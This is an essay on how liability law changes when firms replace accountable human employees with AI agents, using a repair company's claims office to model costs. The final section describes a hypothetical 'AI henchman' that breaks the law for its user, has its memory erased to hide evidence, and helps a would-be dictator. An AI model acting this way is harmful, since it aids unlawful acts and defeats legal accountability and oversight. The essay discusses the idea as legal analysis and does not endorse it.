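# AI agents, liability and the replacement of accountable employees

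## Liability, care and activity: the ideas needed

Liability law determines who pays when one person's activity harms another. It was built around human workers, but businesses now give some of those workers' tasks to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task through many steps and acts on the world with little supervision. Replacing a person with an agent can change who pays for an accident, and how much, even if the job and the harm stay the same. If a firm expects to pay for less of the harm when software does the job, it has a reason to replace people whether or not the software is safer.

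Suppose a company sells home-repair cover. When a customer reports a fault, the company must decide whether to send an engineer, pay for a replacement, refuse the claim, or tell the customer that the repair can wait. It can employ a clerk to make these decisions or use an AI agent. Real companies face this choice, as AI models have started to serve as customer-service representatives (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

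Most wrong decisions hurt only the customer or the company, and the contract between them largely settles who bears the loss. Others hurt outsiders, as when a company tells a customer that a faulty boiler is safe to run until spring and carbon monoxide leaks into the flat above. The neighbour there never dealt with the company and had no say in whether a clerk or a program would answer the customer. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge, and the neighbour is in the same position as the patient.

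### Who might pay, and what liability is for

Somebody has to bear the cost of the neighbour's illness. If a clerk gave the advice, the neighbour can try to sue the clerk, the company, or both. If an agent gave it, there is no clerk to sue, and the program owns nothing. That leaves the deployer, meaning the firm or person that puts the agent to work (here the repair company), and the developer, the company that builds the model or the agent. Either may have an insurer that pays in its place. The victim bears any cost that none of them pays.

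The developer of an AI agent is often several companies. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe a chain in which one company trains a base model, another adapts it and a third offers it to users as a service. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses an older term, the "many hands problem", for the difficulty of assigning responsibility along such a chain.

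Liability has two main purposes. In Kolt's account, it compensates people harmed by unsafe agents and gives those who build and run the agents a reason to be more cautious. In an example of compensation from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to someone's property may have to pay the owner $3,000. Courts can also award money for pain and suffering and, in egregious cases, punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss in order to punish the defendant.

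Liability gives a firm a financial reason to prevent harm when it expects to pay more for the harm than for preventing it. Suppose the repair company could spend $20,000 a year on better safety checks and so prevent $50,000 a year of harm to neighbours. If it expects to pay for all of that harm, the checks save it a net $30,000 a year. If it expects to pay for only a fifth, the checks save it $10,000 but cost $20,000, and a company that looks only at profit will skip them. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a company about to launch an agent, and adds that firms also weigh ethics and reputation. Reputation may matter a good deal. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work in which the bad publicity of a lawsuit deterred companies more than the damages did. The financial calculation is therefore a baseline, and some firms will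 behave better than it predicts.

Liability can achieve one of its two purposes, compensation and deterrence, without the other. If the neighbour's own health insurer covers the hospital bill, the neighbour has most of the money back, but nobody who could have prevented the leak has paid anything. A fine paid to the state penalises whoever caused the leak but gives the neighbour nothing. A liability rule can therefore satisfy the victim and still give a firm little reason to be careful or to prefer the safer worker.

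### Four kinds of liability

The most important rules here come from tort law, which provides remedies for wrongful or injurious conduct. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. Four kinds of liability recur in the debate about AI agents.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The standard case is a motorist who kills someone while looking at a phone. The victim must usually prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law recognises.

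*Strict liability* is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Someone who uses dynamite to clear rock must pay for the cracked walls next door, however careful the blasting was. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) gives dynamite users and lion tamers as the familiar examples, but argues against treating all AI the same way.

*Vicarious liability*, which American lawyers call respondeat superior, is an employer's liability for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. An employer may have to pay if an employee carelessly hits someone while driving a company car on company business, but ordinarily not if the employee crashes on a private trip at the weekend. The employer's liability is strict, but it usually depends on the employee having committed a wrong.

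*Product liability* is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product, such as a chainsaw whose guard comes loose. The victim has to prove the defect and the injury it caused, but generally not carelessness. It is therefore called "strict" liability, which can be misleading when the complaint is about a product's design. Herbosch points out that courts in these cases commonly ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to asking about negligence.

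Under these rules, if the neighbour proves that the clerk gave careless advice about the boiler, the company pays, even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk well. Much of the scholarly disagreement is about whether a deployer is liable for an AI agent's bad advice on the same terms.

The kind of loss matters as well as the kind of liability. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to consider negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. After the leak, the neighbour upstairs has an ordinary claim for injury. If the fire service closes the building and the café on the ground floor loses only a week's takings, the café may have no claim. Much office work can cause mainly this kind of financial loss, whether a person or a program does it.

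### Care and activity

A driver can make an accident less likely by driving more slowly or by driving less. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* uses this example to distinguish care level from activity level. Care level is how much precaution someone takes each time they carry out an activity, and activity level is how often, or on what scale, they carry it out. Both affect expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it causes. Careful driving still injures some pedestrians, so driving more miles injures more of them.

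The distinction between care and activity matters because a negligence rule acts mostly on care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, imagines drivers who always take due care. They are not liable for the accidents that still happen, so they have no financial reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive, and they will drive on a whim. The same is largely true of businesses. Careful taxi drivers have no accident bills to cover, so competition holds fares below the full cost of a ride, passengers take more rides than they would at the full price, and more pedestrians get hurt. Strict liability adds the cost of those accidents to the fare, and this difference is central to Shavell's formal comparison of the two rules.

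Replacing staff with agents changes both the level of care and the level of activity. The care in each decision now depends on which model the company buys, how the company tests it, and how many answers a person checks before they go out, rather than on a clerk's training and attention. The number of decisions changes because each one costs so little. Kolt describes AI agents as operating at a speed and scale that make the usual ways of monitoring a human agent ineffective. The same speed lets a firm do far more of what it already does.

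An invented example shows how total harm can rise even when care improves. Suppose the clerks handle 10,000 claims a year and give dangerous advice on one in every 1,000, or ten a year. An agent gives dangerous advice on only one in every 2,000, but because it is cheap to run, the company expands to 40,000 claims and the dangerous answers rise to twenty. The agent is safer per answer, but the neighbours as a group are worse off. The expansion may still be worthwhile, since the extra 30,000 customers got an answer they presumably wanted, and some of them might otherwise have done something more dangerous with their boilers. But if liability depends only on care, the company may have no reason to weigh the ten extra dangerous answers against those benefits.

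The line between care and activity is less clear than the driving example suggests. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shop because it is prettier, and so exposes more pedestrians to risk. Few judges would let a jury call that negligent. But releasing an AI model that may behave dangerously can be described either as releasing too much or as releasing without enough care. Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural and expects courts to hear claims that such a release was negligent.

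The repair company's conduct can also be described in two ways. It has either taken up a new activity, running AI agents, or continued an old one, answering questions about boilers, by a method that may be more or less careful. A court can ask whether a reasonable firm would have kept the clerk under the second description, but it may never reach that question under the first. Ayres and Balkin want the law to address it, since they count the choice to use AI at all among the risks that regulation has to govern.

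### Whether existing law is enough

Scholars disagree about how well present law handles these problems. Herbosch, who gives the most thorough defence of it cited here, holds that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted refinements, such as treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict. Henderson argues that negligence and product liability have a long record of dealing with new technologies, and would leave insurance to fill most of the remaining gaps in compensation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues legal statements on new technology, took a similar view in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its conclusion that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime. The taskforce's statement, Lavy,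 Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, is about unintended harm.

The opposing argument is that employer liability attaches to what employees do, and algorithms are not employees, so a company that automates moves its conduct out of the rule's reach. An early version on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) predicted that growing automation would all but guarantee that corporations escape accountability. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, goes further and asserts that some corporations have already found the loophole and are automating quickly to limit their liability. The paper proposes treating an algorithm as an employee, for liability purposes, where a corporation has substantial control over it and draws substantial benefit from it. Kolt worries that if a firm is liable only for agents it controls closely, it can reduce its exposure by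 controlling them less.

Several writers fall between these positions. Ayres and Balkin worry that rules requiring intention will shield the use of AI agents from liability, because software has no intentions. They think the law can already address this through objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do. In their view, using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for governing AI developers but still finds a "remedial black-hole" in it. If a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, the consumer may have no one to sue under current negligence law.

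Part of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. The defenders mostly ask whether courts can fit AI into existing categories and give deserving victims a remedy. Diamantis asks what happens to a company's liability when it automates. Both sides could be right, because the law might give the neighbour upstairs a workable claim against the developer if the agent is proved to be badly designed, while the repair company still pays less than it would have for a careless clerk. That difference is what matters to a firm choosing between an agent and a clerk, and it could exist even if the law is broadly adequate.

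The defenders' case is also limited in time. Herbosch's 2025 journal article covers only systems that perform specific tasks and lack general intelligence, and Herbosch concedes in the later essay that rapid progress may require more fundamental reform. Ramakrishnan, writing a year later, describes the models inside today's agents as among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. The claim that companies automate to escape liability needs evidence that they choose machines for that reason and not simply because machines are cheaper.

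The inquiry starts with the calculation a firm would make. It then compares what the firm is liable for when a person or an AI agent does the work, including wrongs that require intent, and looks for evidence that liability shifts work from one to the other. Finally, it considers possible corrections: strict liability, dividing liability between developer and deployer, registering agents, and compulsory insurance.

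## Working out whether liability favours the machine

A firm choosing between an employee and an AI agent weighs many costs besides liability. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) lists payroll taxes, health insurance, holidays and training for the employee, and licence fees, repairs and software updates for the machine. Abbott expects tort liability to be only one factor in any single decision, but to influence automation in the aggregate. An assessor has to separate liability from the other factors to see which option it favours.

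### The test

A firm can give a task, such as deciding a claim, to an employee or an AI agent. For each option, let *c* be the running cost of each decision, *h* the expected harm to other people, and *s* the share of that harm the firm expects to pay for. A firm that looks only at money picks the option with the smaller *c* + *s·h*. Society bears all of the harm, whoever pays, so the better option for society is the one with the smaller *c* + *h*.

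The gap between the two sums is (1 − *s*)*h*, the unpaid harm. Unpaid harm makes a worker look cheaper to the firm than it really is. Since this can be true of the employee as well as the agent, the choice depends on the difference:

*Machine's liability advantage = (1 − s)h for the agent, less (1 − s)h for the employee.*

A positive result means that liability pushes the firm towards the agent, and a negative result means that it pushes the firm towards the employee. The firm's saving from a switch equals society's saving plus the machine's liability advantage, so the firm makes a harmful switch only when that advantage is larger than the overall loss from the switch. A positive advantage does not by itself show that replacing the employee is a mistake.

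The formula counts harm to "other people" because customers can partly protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, imagine a widget that costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm to its owner. Buyers who know about the risk treat the price as $11, so the seller loses sales because of the danger even if nobody can sue. Buyers who think the harm is only $0.75 will buy too many widgets. The neighbour above the faulty boiler is not a customer and cannot respond by buying less. So *h* should include all harm to outsiders, plus any harm to customers that they fail to foresee.

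The share *s* should include payments the firm makes indirectly. Abbott notes that a business may not be directly liable for what an autonomous computer does, because claims will generally be against the manufacturer and others in the supply chain, but that suppliers can pass the cost on in higher prices. If the developer adds $1 to the price of each decision to cover expected claims, the firm is paying for $1 of harm. The assessor has to count that dollar in *s·h* and subtract it from *c* to avoid counting it twice.

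### The claims office

Suppose a clerk at the repair company costs $8 a decision and makes a harmful error once in 1,000 decisions. Each error does $2,000 of harm to outsiders on average, so the expected harm is $2 a decision and the total cost is $10. An agent costs $6 a decision but makes three such errors in 1,000. Its expected harm is $6 and its total cost is $12, so society does better with the clerk.

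If the company pays for all of the clerk's errors and none of the agent's, the clerk costs it $10 a decision and the agent $6, so it switches to the agent. Over 10,000 decisions a year, the company saves $40,000, but the neighbours bear $60,000 of uncompensated harm. Society therefore loses $20,000 a year, or $2 a decision.

The law can prevent this switch without making the company pay for all of the agent's harm. If the company pays for two-thirds of it, the agent costs the company $10 ($6 plus $4 for harm), the same as the clerk. Any larger share keeps the clerk in the job. The table shows several combinations. In every row, the total cost to society is $10 for the clerk and $12 for the agent.

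| Share of harm the company pays | Clerk's cost to the company | Agent's cost to the company | Machine's liability advantage | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for the clerk, none for the agent | $10.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | Agent |
| All for the clerk, two-thirds for the agent | $10.00 | $10.00 | $2.00 | Either |
| Half for both | $9.00 | $9.00 | $2.00 | Either |
| One-fifth for both | $8.40 | $7.20 | $3.20 | Agent |
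| All for both | $10.00 | $12.00 | $0.00 | Clerk |

The rows with equal shares are perhaps the least intuitive. The company pays one-fifth of the harm whether a person or a machine causes it, yet it still makes the wrong choice. The four-fifths it doesn't pay is a larger sum for the more dangerous worker, so that worker gets the bigger subsidy. Treating people and machines alike removes the distortion only if the company pays for all of the harm, or if both are equally dangerous.

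Suppose the agent errs only once in 1,000, like the clerk. Its total cost is then $8 against the clerk's $10, and switching is right under every liability rule. An agent somewhat worse than the clerk can still be worth using, because its total cost stays under $10 at any error rate below two in 1,000. Herbosch accepts that cost savings may justify an agent that underperforms humans. The neighbours could reasonably object that the company gets the savings while they suffer the extra errors. If the company had to compensate them in full, it would still switch, and they would have less reason to object.

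### Common mistakes

Employers do not pay for every human error. Abbott points out that businesses can limit their vicarious liability by using independent contractors, and that they are not generally liable for employees' intentional wrongs. Some human errors involve no negligence. If the company pays for only half of the harm the clerk causes, the clerk costs it $9, and it stops switching to the agent once it has to pay for half of the harm the agent causes, rather than two-thirds. If it pays for none of the clerk's harm, that threshold falls to one-third. An assessor who assumes that the employer was liable for all of the clerk's harm will overstate both the bias towards the machine and the correction needed.

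Lawsuits also miss much of the harm. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, a page on the legal information site Justia, gives the example of a manufacturer whose defective bolts go unrecognised in four out of five of the accidents they cause. The manufacturer has too little reason to prevent defects unless it expects to pay five times the damage when someone does trace an accident to its bolts. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

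The same problem can mislead the assessor, because a firm's claims records show *s·h*, not *h*. Suppose one in five of the repair company's victims sues and recovers the full loss, whether the clerk or the agent made the mistake. The records will show $0.40 of harm per decision for the clerk and $1.20 for the agent. Adding the running costs gives $8.40 for the clerk and $7.20 for the agent, so the agent looks like the better choice for everyone, even though the true totals are still $10 for the clerk and $12 for the agent.

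American health insurance illustrates how rarely people contest a decision. Consumers appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied in-network claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed, according to figures from the health-policy organisation KFF quoted in Likelier's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Roughly one denial in every 950 was therefore overturned. If just 1% of all the denials were wrong, a count of overturned ones would miss nearly nine-tenths of the errors. However, these figures don't show the true error rate. The insurers' trade group AHIP, quoted in Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*, attributes the vast majority of denials to causes such as incomplete or duplicate submissions and services the plan does not cover. These disputes are also between insurers and their own customers, whereas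 an injured outsider may not even know that a claims office made a decision.

Legal costs can also change whether liability favours the machine. Damages move money from one person to another, but lawyers' time is a real cost to society. Justia reports that victims who file claims receive on average 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the American tort system, with the rest going to attorneys' fees and insurance expenses. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) likewise find that moving a dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

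At Justia's rate, getting $2 to the people harmed by the clerk takes about $2.35 in fees and expenses, which raises the clerk's total cost from $10 to $12.35. If the agent's victims never recover anything, there are no such expenses and its total stays at $12. On these figures, switching to the agent no longer wastes money overall, although it leaves the victims with nothing. The clerk would still be cheaper for society if delivering $1 of compensation took less than $1 in expenses. This is a reason to look for cheap ways of making firms pay, and to remember that adding up costs leaves out the value of compensating people.

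The firm's own legal bills count toward what it spends on an error. If it compensates a victim for $2,000 of harm and pays its lawyers $1,000, it has spent $3,000, so *s* for that error is 1.5. Insurance can lower *s*. Justia notes that firms may expect to pay less than the harm they cause if they are insured and their premiums do not rise in step with that harm.

Reputation can also change the firm's choice. If every harmful error, by clerk or agent, cost the company more than $2,000 in lost business, it would keep the clerk even if it faced no liability for the agent. Polinsky and Shavell describe five case studies by John Graham of vehicle safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, in which manufacturers responded mainly to concern about their reputations and to pressure from regulators. Graham did not find liability necessary for any of the improvements, though it may have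 hastened some. But car buyers worry about their own safety, while a repair company's customers may care less about harm to the flat upstairs, or never hear about it. The effect of reputation is therefore probably weaker for harm to outsiders.

Good law can also lead to replacement when the machine is safer. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, expect machine error to be so much less costly than human negligence that encouraging the move to robots would alone cut accident costs dramatically. Abbott illustrates this with two vehicles that each travel ten billion miles. A human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer driver one per billion, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total only to 101, whereas replacing the human with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20.

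These numbers are for a machine that is already much safer than a person. Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, a draft paper on self-driving cars, does not make that assumption. The modelled car avoids every accident in the situations its designers anticipated but does nothing useful in the others, where the potential victim must take all the precautions. Suppose an encounter with a human driver costs society $2 in precautions and accidents, and an encounter with a self-driving car outside its range costs $10. The car then has to handle more than 80% of situations to be worth adopting, and a higher proportion once the cost of designing it is included. Whether replacement is good therefore depends on the machine, and a firm could be right to automate one task and wrong to automate another.

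### When liability keeps a more dangerous person in the job

Liability can also hold back a switch that should happen. Abbott thinks American law does this by judging people under negligence and machines under the stricter rules for products. Abbott argues that if the two cost the same to employ, the business will prefer the person. Talley reaches a similar conclusion about self-driving cars where product liability is truly strict. The owner of a self-driving car would bear the accident risk that careful human drivers leave with their victims, so too few people would adopt one.

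Suppose the claims office is in this position. The clerk still costs $8 a decision but now errs three times in 1,000, for a total of $14 including the harm. Most of the errors are ones a careful person could make, so the company expects to pay for only a third of the harm. The agent costs $10 and errs once in 1,000, for a total of $12, and the company expects to pay for all of the harm. The company therefore expects to pay $10 a decision with the clerk and $12 with the agent, so it keeps the clerk. The machine's liability advantage is minus $4. Society loses $2 a decision, and outsiders suffer three errors in every 1,000 decisions instead of one.

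This can happen even if the agent is both safer and cheaper to run. If the agent cost $7 to run, its total cost to the company would be $9. The company would still keep the clerk if it expected to pay for less than a sixth of the harm the clerk causes.

Reducing liability for the machine, as Abbott proposes for machines that are safer than a reasonable person, would do little to solve the problem in the example with the $10 agent. The agent causes only $2 of harm, so even if the company paid for none of it, the agent and the human would each cost it $10. Making the company pay for more of the human's harm would work better, since it would switch to the agent once it had to pay for more than two-thirds of that harm. Abbott also proposes a way to do this. Once computers are safer than people and practical to substitute for them, courts would judge people by what a computer would have done.

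Liability may have kept dangerous planes in use in the small-aircraft industry. Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to figures that Polinsky and Shavell cite. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, find that this increase reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%, and owners kept flying older planes. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led people to buy homebuilt planes, which have higher accident and fatality rates.

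The aircraft study is about old and new machines rather than people and machines, but the mechanism is the same. Liability added to the price of the safer option but not to that of the more dangerous one. It is uncertain how much of the fall in sales was due to liability. Polinsky and Shavell quote a warning about an earlier study of the same industry, that other influences on accidents may have been changing at the same time.

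Abbott's premise is also disputed because, as Talley too observes, "strict" product liability often amounts to negligence. In those cases, *s* for the machine may be well below 1. Abbott's comparison also depends on suppliers passing their liability on to the business that uses the machine. If they pass on little of it, the business may pay less in liability than it did for the employee, even though the law as a whole treats machines more strictly. Whether liability favours the machine therefore depends on the facts of each case.

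### What an assessor can measure

Running costs are the easiest input to measure, since payroll records and supplier contracts show most of them. Payroll taxes are a cost to the firm, but for society they are mostly a transfer to the government. A firm that automates to avoid them is responding to a tax incentive, so the assessor should not attribute that choice to liability.

In principle, the company can measure both error rates by having independent reviewers check a random sample of the clerk's past decisions, then running the agent on the same cases before it deals with any customers. But harmful errors are rare, so small samples are unreliable. Suppose the clerk makes one error in 1,000 decisions and the agent makes three. In a sample of 1,000, the agent still has about a one-in-five chance of making no more than one error and looking as good as the clerk. A sample of 10,000 would usually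 reveal the difference, since the agent would make about 30 errors and the clerk about 10.

The average harm per error is much harder to establish. An average of $2,000 could mean that every error does $2,000 of damage, or that one error in 1,000 causes a poisoning that does $2 million of damage and the rest do none. In the second case the company would expect one poisoning in every million decisions by the clerk, so its own records would probably show none. The assessor has to estimate the figure from medical costs, insurers' data and similar accidents elsewhere. This estimate can change the answer. In the original example, the clerk is the better choice only if the average error does more than $1,000 of harm. Below that, the agent's lower running cost outweighs its extra errors.

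The share *s* always has to be estimated. Past payments show how much a firm paid for human errors, but the total harm is unknown for the reasons above. For agents there may be few past payments, and the legal position can change. Ramakrishnan, for instance, wants courts to extend negligence to economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. The firm's decision also depends on the share it expects to pay, which may differ from the share it ends up paying. Justia gives the example of companies that made or used asbestos before anyone had identified its dangers. They expected no liability, so liability gave them no specific reason to take precautions. Insurance quotes, money set aside for claims and the indemnity terms in a supplier's contract are probably the best evidence of what a firm expects to pay.

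The test also treats *h* as fixed when *s* changes. A company that had to pay for its agent's mistakes might keep the agent and add human checks, or it might change nothing. Polinsky and Shavell report a study of a childhood vaccine in which lawsuits against manufacturers rose from an average of two a year to 217 within a decade, while the vaccine's safety stayed the same. An assessor who expects more checking should repeat the calculation with the lower error rate and the higher running cost.

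The value of *s* for the agent is usually the least certain input, so it makes sense to leave it until last and calculate its break-even value. In the original example, if the company pays for between half and all of the clerk's harm, the break-even value for the agent is between half and two-thirds. The company will make the harmful switch if it expects to pay for a smaller share than that. A lawyer who thinks the true share is between 10% and 40% does not need to be more precise, because the whole range is below the threshold. If the estimate were 40% to 80%, the assessor would need to know more about the law, because the true share could be on either side of the threshold.

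## What a firm and its employee answer for when a person does the work

How much human error a firm pays for depends mainly on its vicarious liability for its employees' wrongs. Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American version of the rule. A restatement summarizes judge-made law, and courts often follow it but do not have to.

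### From the clerk's mistake to the company's bill

To make the repair company pay for a clerk's bad advice about the boiler, the neighbour upstairs has to show that the clerk was its employee and committed a tort, such as negligence, within the scope of the job.

The Restatement defines an employee as someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. The clerk works from the company's script on the company's system, and so easily meets this definition. Leaving the clerk unsupervised wouldn't change that, because the right to control is enough.

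The tort can be harder to show. Suppose the clerk asked every question a reasonable clerk would ask, and the customer wrongly said that the carbon monoxide alarm was working. The clerk was not negligent, so neither the clerk nor the company owes the neighbour anything. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that under proposals to extend the rule to software, a court would first need a way to call the software's behaviour tortious.

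Scope of employment covers work the employer assigns and other conduct subject to its control. A clerk who skips the safety questions to get through more calls is still doing the assigned work, and the company pays even if it had forbidden the shortcut. If the clerk instead copies down a customer's number and harasses her at night, he is pursuing his own purpose, so under section 7.07 the company probably doesn't pay.

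Courts have long disagreed about the cases in between. Douglas (1929), in *Vicarious Liability and Administration of Risk*, imagines a driver who should be delivering coal but takes a private fifty-mile trip and carelessly injures someone on the way. The employer would not be liable under a test based on the driver's purpose, but could be under a test based on where a delivery driver might be expected to be, if the accident happened in that area. California's jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment* (2025), is also fairly broad, covering both conduct reasonably related to the employee's tasks and conduct reasonably foreseeable given the employer's business.

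An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising a worker. A casebook on H2O, a platform for open legal textbooks, gives the example of hiring someone to deliver pizza while knowing that he likes to drive blindfolded. The repair company might be negligent if it kept a clerk on the phones after several complaints about the same dangerous advice. The neighbour would have to prove what the company did wrong, so this claim usually takes more work than a vicarious liability claim. Such a claim matters most when the worker is not an employee.

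### The exception for contractors

A business is generally not liable for the torts of an independent contractor. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, goes through the ten factors that an earlier restatement listed for telling contractors from employees. They include how much control the agreement gives the business, whether the worker has a distinct occupation, who supplies the tools, how long the engagement lasts, and whether the pay is by the hour or by the job. A heating engineer who brings her own tools, charges by the visit and works for a dozen firms is probably a contractor. If she carelessly leaves a flue disconnected and this harms a neighbour, the neighbour can sue her but perhaps not the repair company that sent her.

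Even when the engineer is an independent contractor, the company is liable if it was negligent itself, if the work was inherently dangerous, or if the law does not let the company delegate the duty. It can also be liable if its conduct led people to reasonably believe that the engineer was acting for it. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) argues that the usual account, in which firms answer for contractors only in unusual circumstances, is incomplete.

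Van Loo notes that businesses increasingly rely on outside providers such as call centres, debt collectors and delivery services. If the repair company has already outsourced its phone line, the call centre employs the clerk, and the repair company may be paying for very little of the harm the clerk causes. Replacing the call centre with an AI agent might then leave the repair company's liability unchanged, or even increase it. An assessor should therefore find out who employs the clerk before estimating what the company pays for the clerk's errors.

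### Why a careful employer should pay

Dalley (2011), in *A Theory of Agency Law*, gives a general justification for holding a company liable even when it hired and supervised its staff well, which can seem unfair. She argues that the law lets people act through others, and should also stop them from using others to escape the consequences of their choices. Sykes's argument is more specific. It relies on many employees being judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause.

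Suppose again that the clerk costs $8 a decision and causes $2 of expected harm, all of it from one careless $2 million poisoning in every million decisions. The clerk has $20,000 in savings. If only the clerk were liable, the victim of a poisoning would collect $20,000 and bear the other $1.98 million, which is $1.98 a decision. The company and the clerk together would treat the work as costing $8.02 a decision, although it really costs $10.

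Sykes identifies two main distortions that result. First, the clerk takes too little care. A follow-up call that costs 50 cents a decision and halves the risk of poisoning prevents $1 of harm but saves the clerk only a cent. Second, the company does too much business, because its prices leave out most of the expected harm. Neither party is likely to fix the problem voluntarily. Insurance for the clerk would protect the neighbours, but the premium would use up the profit that the company and the clerk make by not paying for the harm.

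Under vicarious liability, the company has to pay the missing $1.98, so the follow-up call is now worth making and the price of insurance has to reflect the risk.

The company still has to get the clerk to make the call. Sykes finds that this depends on how much it costs the employer to observe the work. If the company records its calls, it can order the clerk to follow up and dismiss a clerk who doesn't. This costs little, and a careful clerk needn't worry about paying for an accident that happens anyway.

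An engineer who works alone in people's homes is harder to supervise, because the company may learn only whether an accident happened and then has to reward or punish that result. A $2 million penalty deters someone who has $20,000 no more than a $20,000 penalty does. The company could pay a bonus for an accident-free year, or punish a small mistake more heavily than the harm it did, which a court awarding ordinary compensation cannot do. Sykes doubts that financial incentives of any kind have much effect on carelessness that is only a momentary lapse. But even if the engineer becomes no more careful, the company bears the full cost of the accidents, so it has a reason to turn down jobs that aren't worth the risk.

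If the clerk could pay any judgment and negotiate easily with the company, it would hardly matter which of them the law made liable, since they could agree to share the cost the same way under either rule. Vicarious liability does the most good when the worker is poor relative to the harm. An AI agent that owns nothing is an extreme case. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) uses the comparison with people who cannot pay a judgment to argue that whoever controls the software should pay.

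Sykes's reasoning also makes the contractor exception hard to defend, because a contractor can be as poor as an employee. The legal test depends on how much control the agreement provides for, not on whether the contractor can pay, so a business can avoid liability by agreeing not to control the work. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) conclude in *Beyond Master-Servant* that vicarious liability as it stands fails to regulate risk efficiently. It discourages organisations from controlling contractors, even where control is the best way to make contractors careful, and encourages organisations to hire contractors who cannot pay. Kolt worries about a version of the same problem, that firms will loosen their control over AI agents.

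Using a contractor who cannot pay damages can leave a firm worse off. *Liability and organizational choice* points out that nearly insolvent contractors take the wrong amount of care, and that the resulting liability can outweigh what the firm saves.

### What the employee has to lose

The clerk remains liable even when the company is vicariously liable. The neighbour can sue both, but cannot collect more than the total loss. Under the traditional rule, a company that pays can recover the money from the clerk. The clerk can also lose the job and may have to explain why to the next employer.

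Some workers can lose their whole occupation. An engineer who loses the licence needed to work on gas appliances can't do that work at another firm. O'Keefe and colleagues describe similar exclusions in American law. People who violate certain laws can lose the right to serve as officers or directors of public companies, and people with felony convictions usually cannot get a security clearance.

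Serious wrongs can also lead to prosecution. A worker who breaks the law on a manager's orders remains personally liable for it.

These risks can stop conduct that the firm's own liability would not. Suppose the repair company's managers want clerks to tell every customer with a faulty boiler that it is safe until spring. They expect this to save $5 million a year in call-outs and cost $3 million in claims. A company that looks only at money would go ahead. The clerks would get little or none of the $2 million profit, but each would risk dismissal and perhaps prosecution if the truth came out. The managers would have to find enough people willing to take that risk, and some managers would be taking it themselves.

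Making the company pay $6 million instead of $3 million might also stop the plan, because it would remove the profit, but only if the managers expect the company to pay the full amount. The clerks' personal risk can stop the plan even when the law sets the company's liability too low, because it gives people other than the company's owners a reason to object.

### Refusing an unlawful order

An employee who objects to an unlawful instruction has strong legal grounds for doing so. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents, including employees, to comply with *lawful* instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a promise to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, although the extent of that right is unclear.

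People refuse to break the law partly because they fear punishment, but many also think they ought to obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast them with an "AI henchman", an AI agent that is loyal to its user and follows the law only when breaking it would be bad for that user. Such an agent has no prison sentence to fear and no reason to testify against its user in return for leniency. Its user may also be able to erase its memory, leaving investigators with less evidence.

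The article's main concern is government. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, and some might refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle. Private firms also depend on their staff, though less dramatically. Committing fraud may require an accountant to sign something false, and the accountant may refuse or call a regulator.

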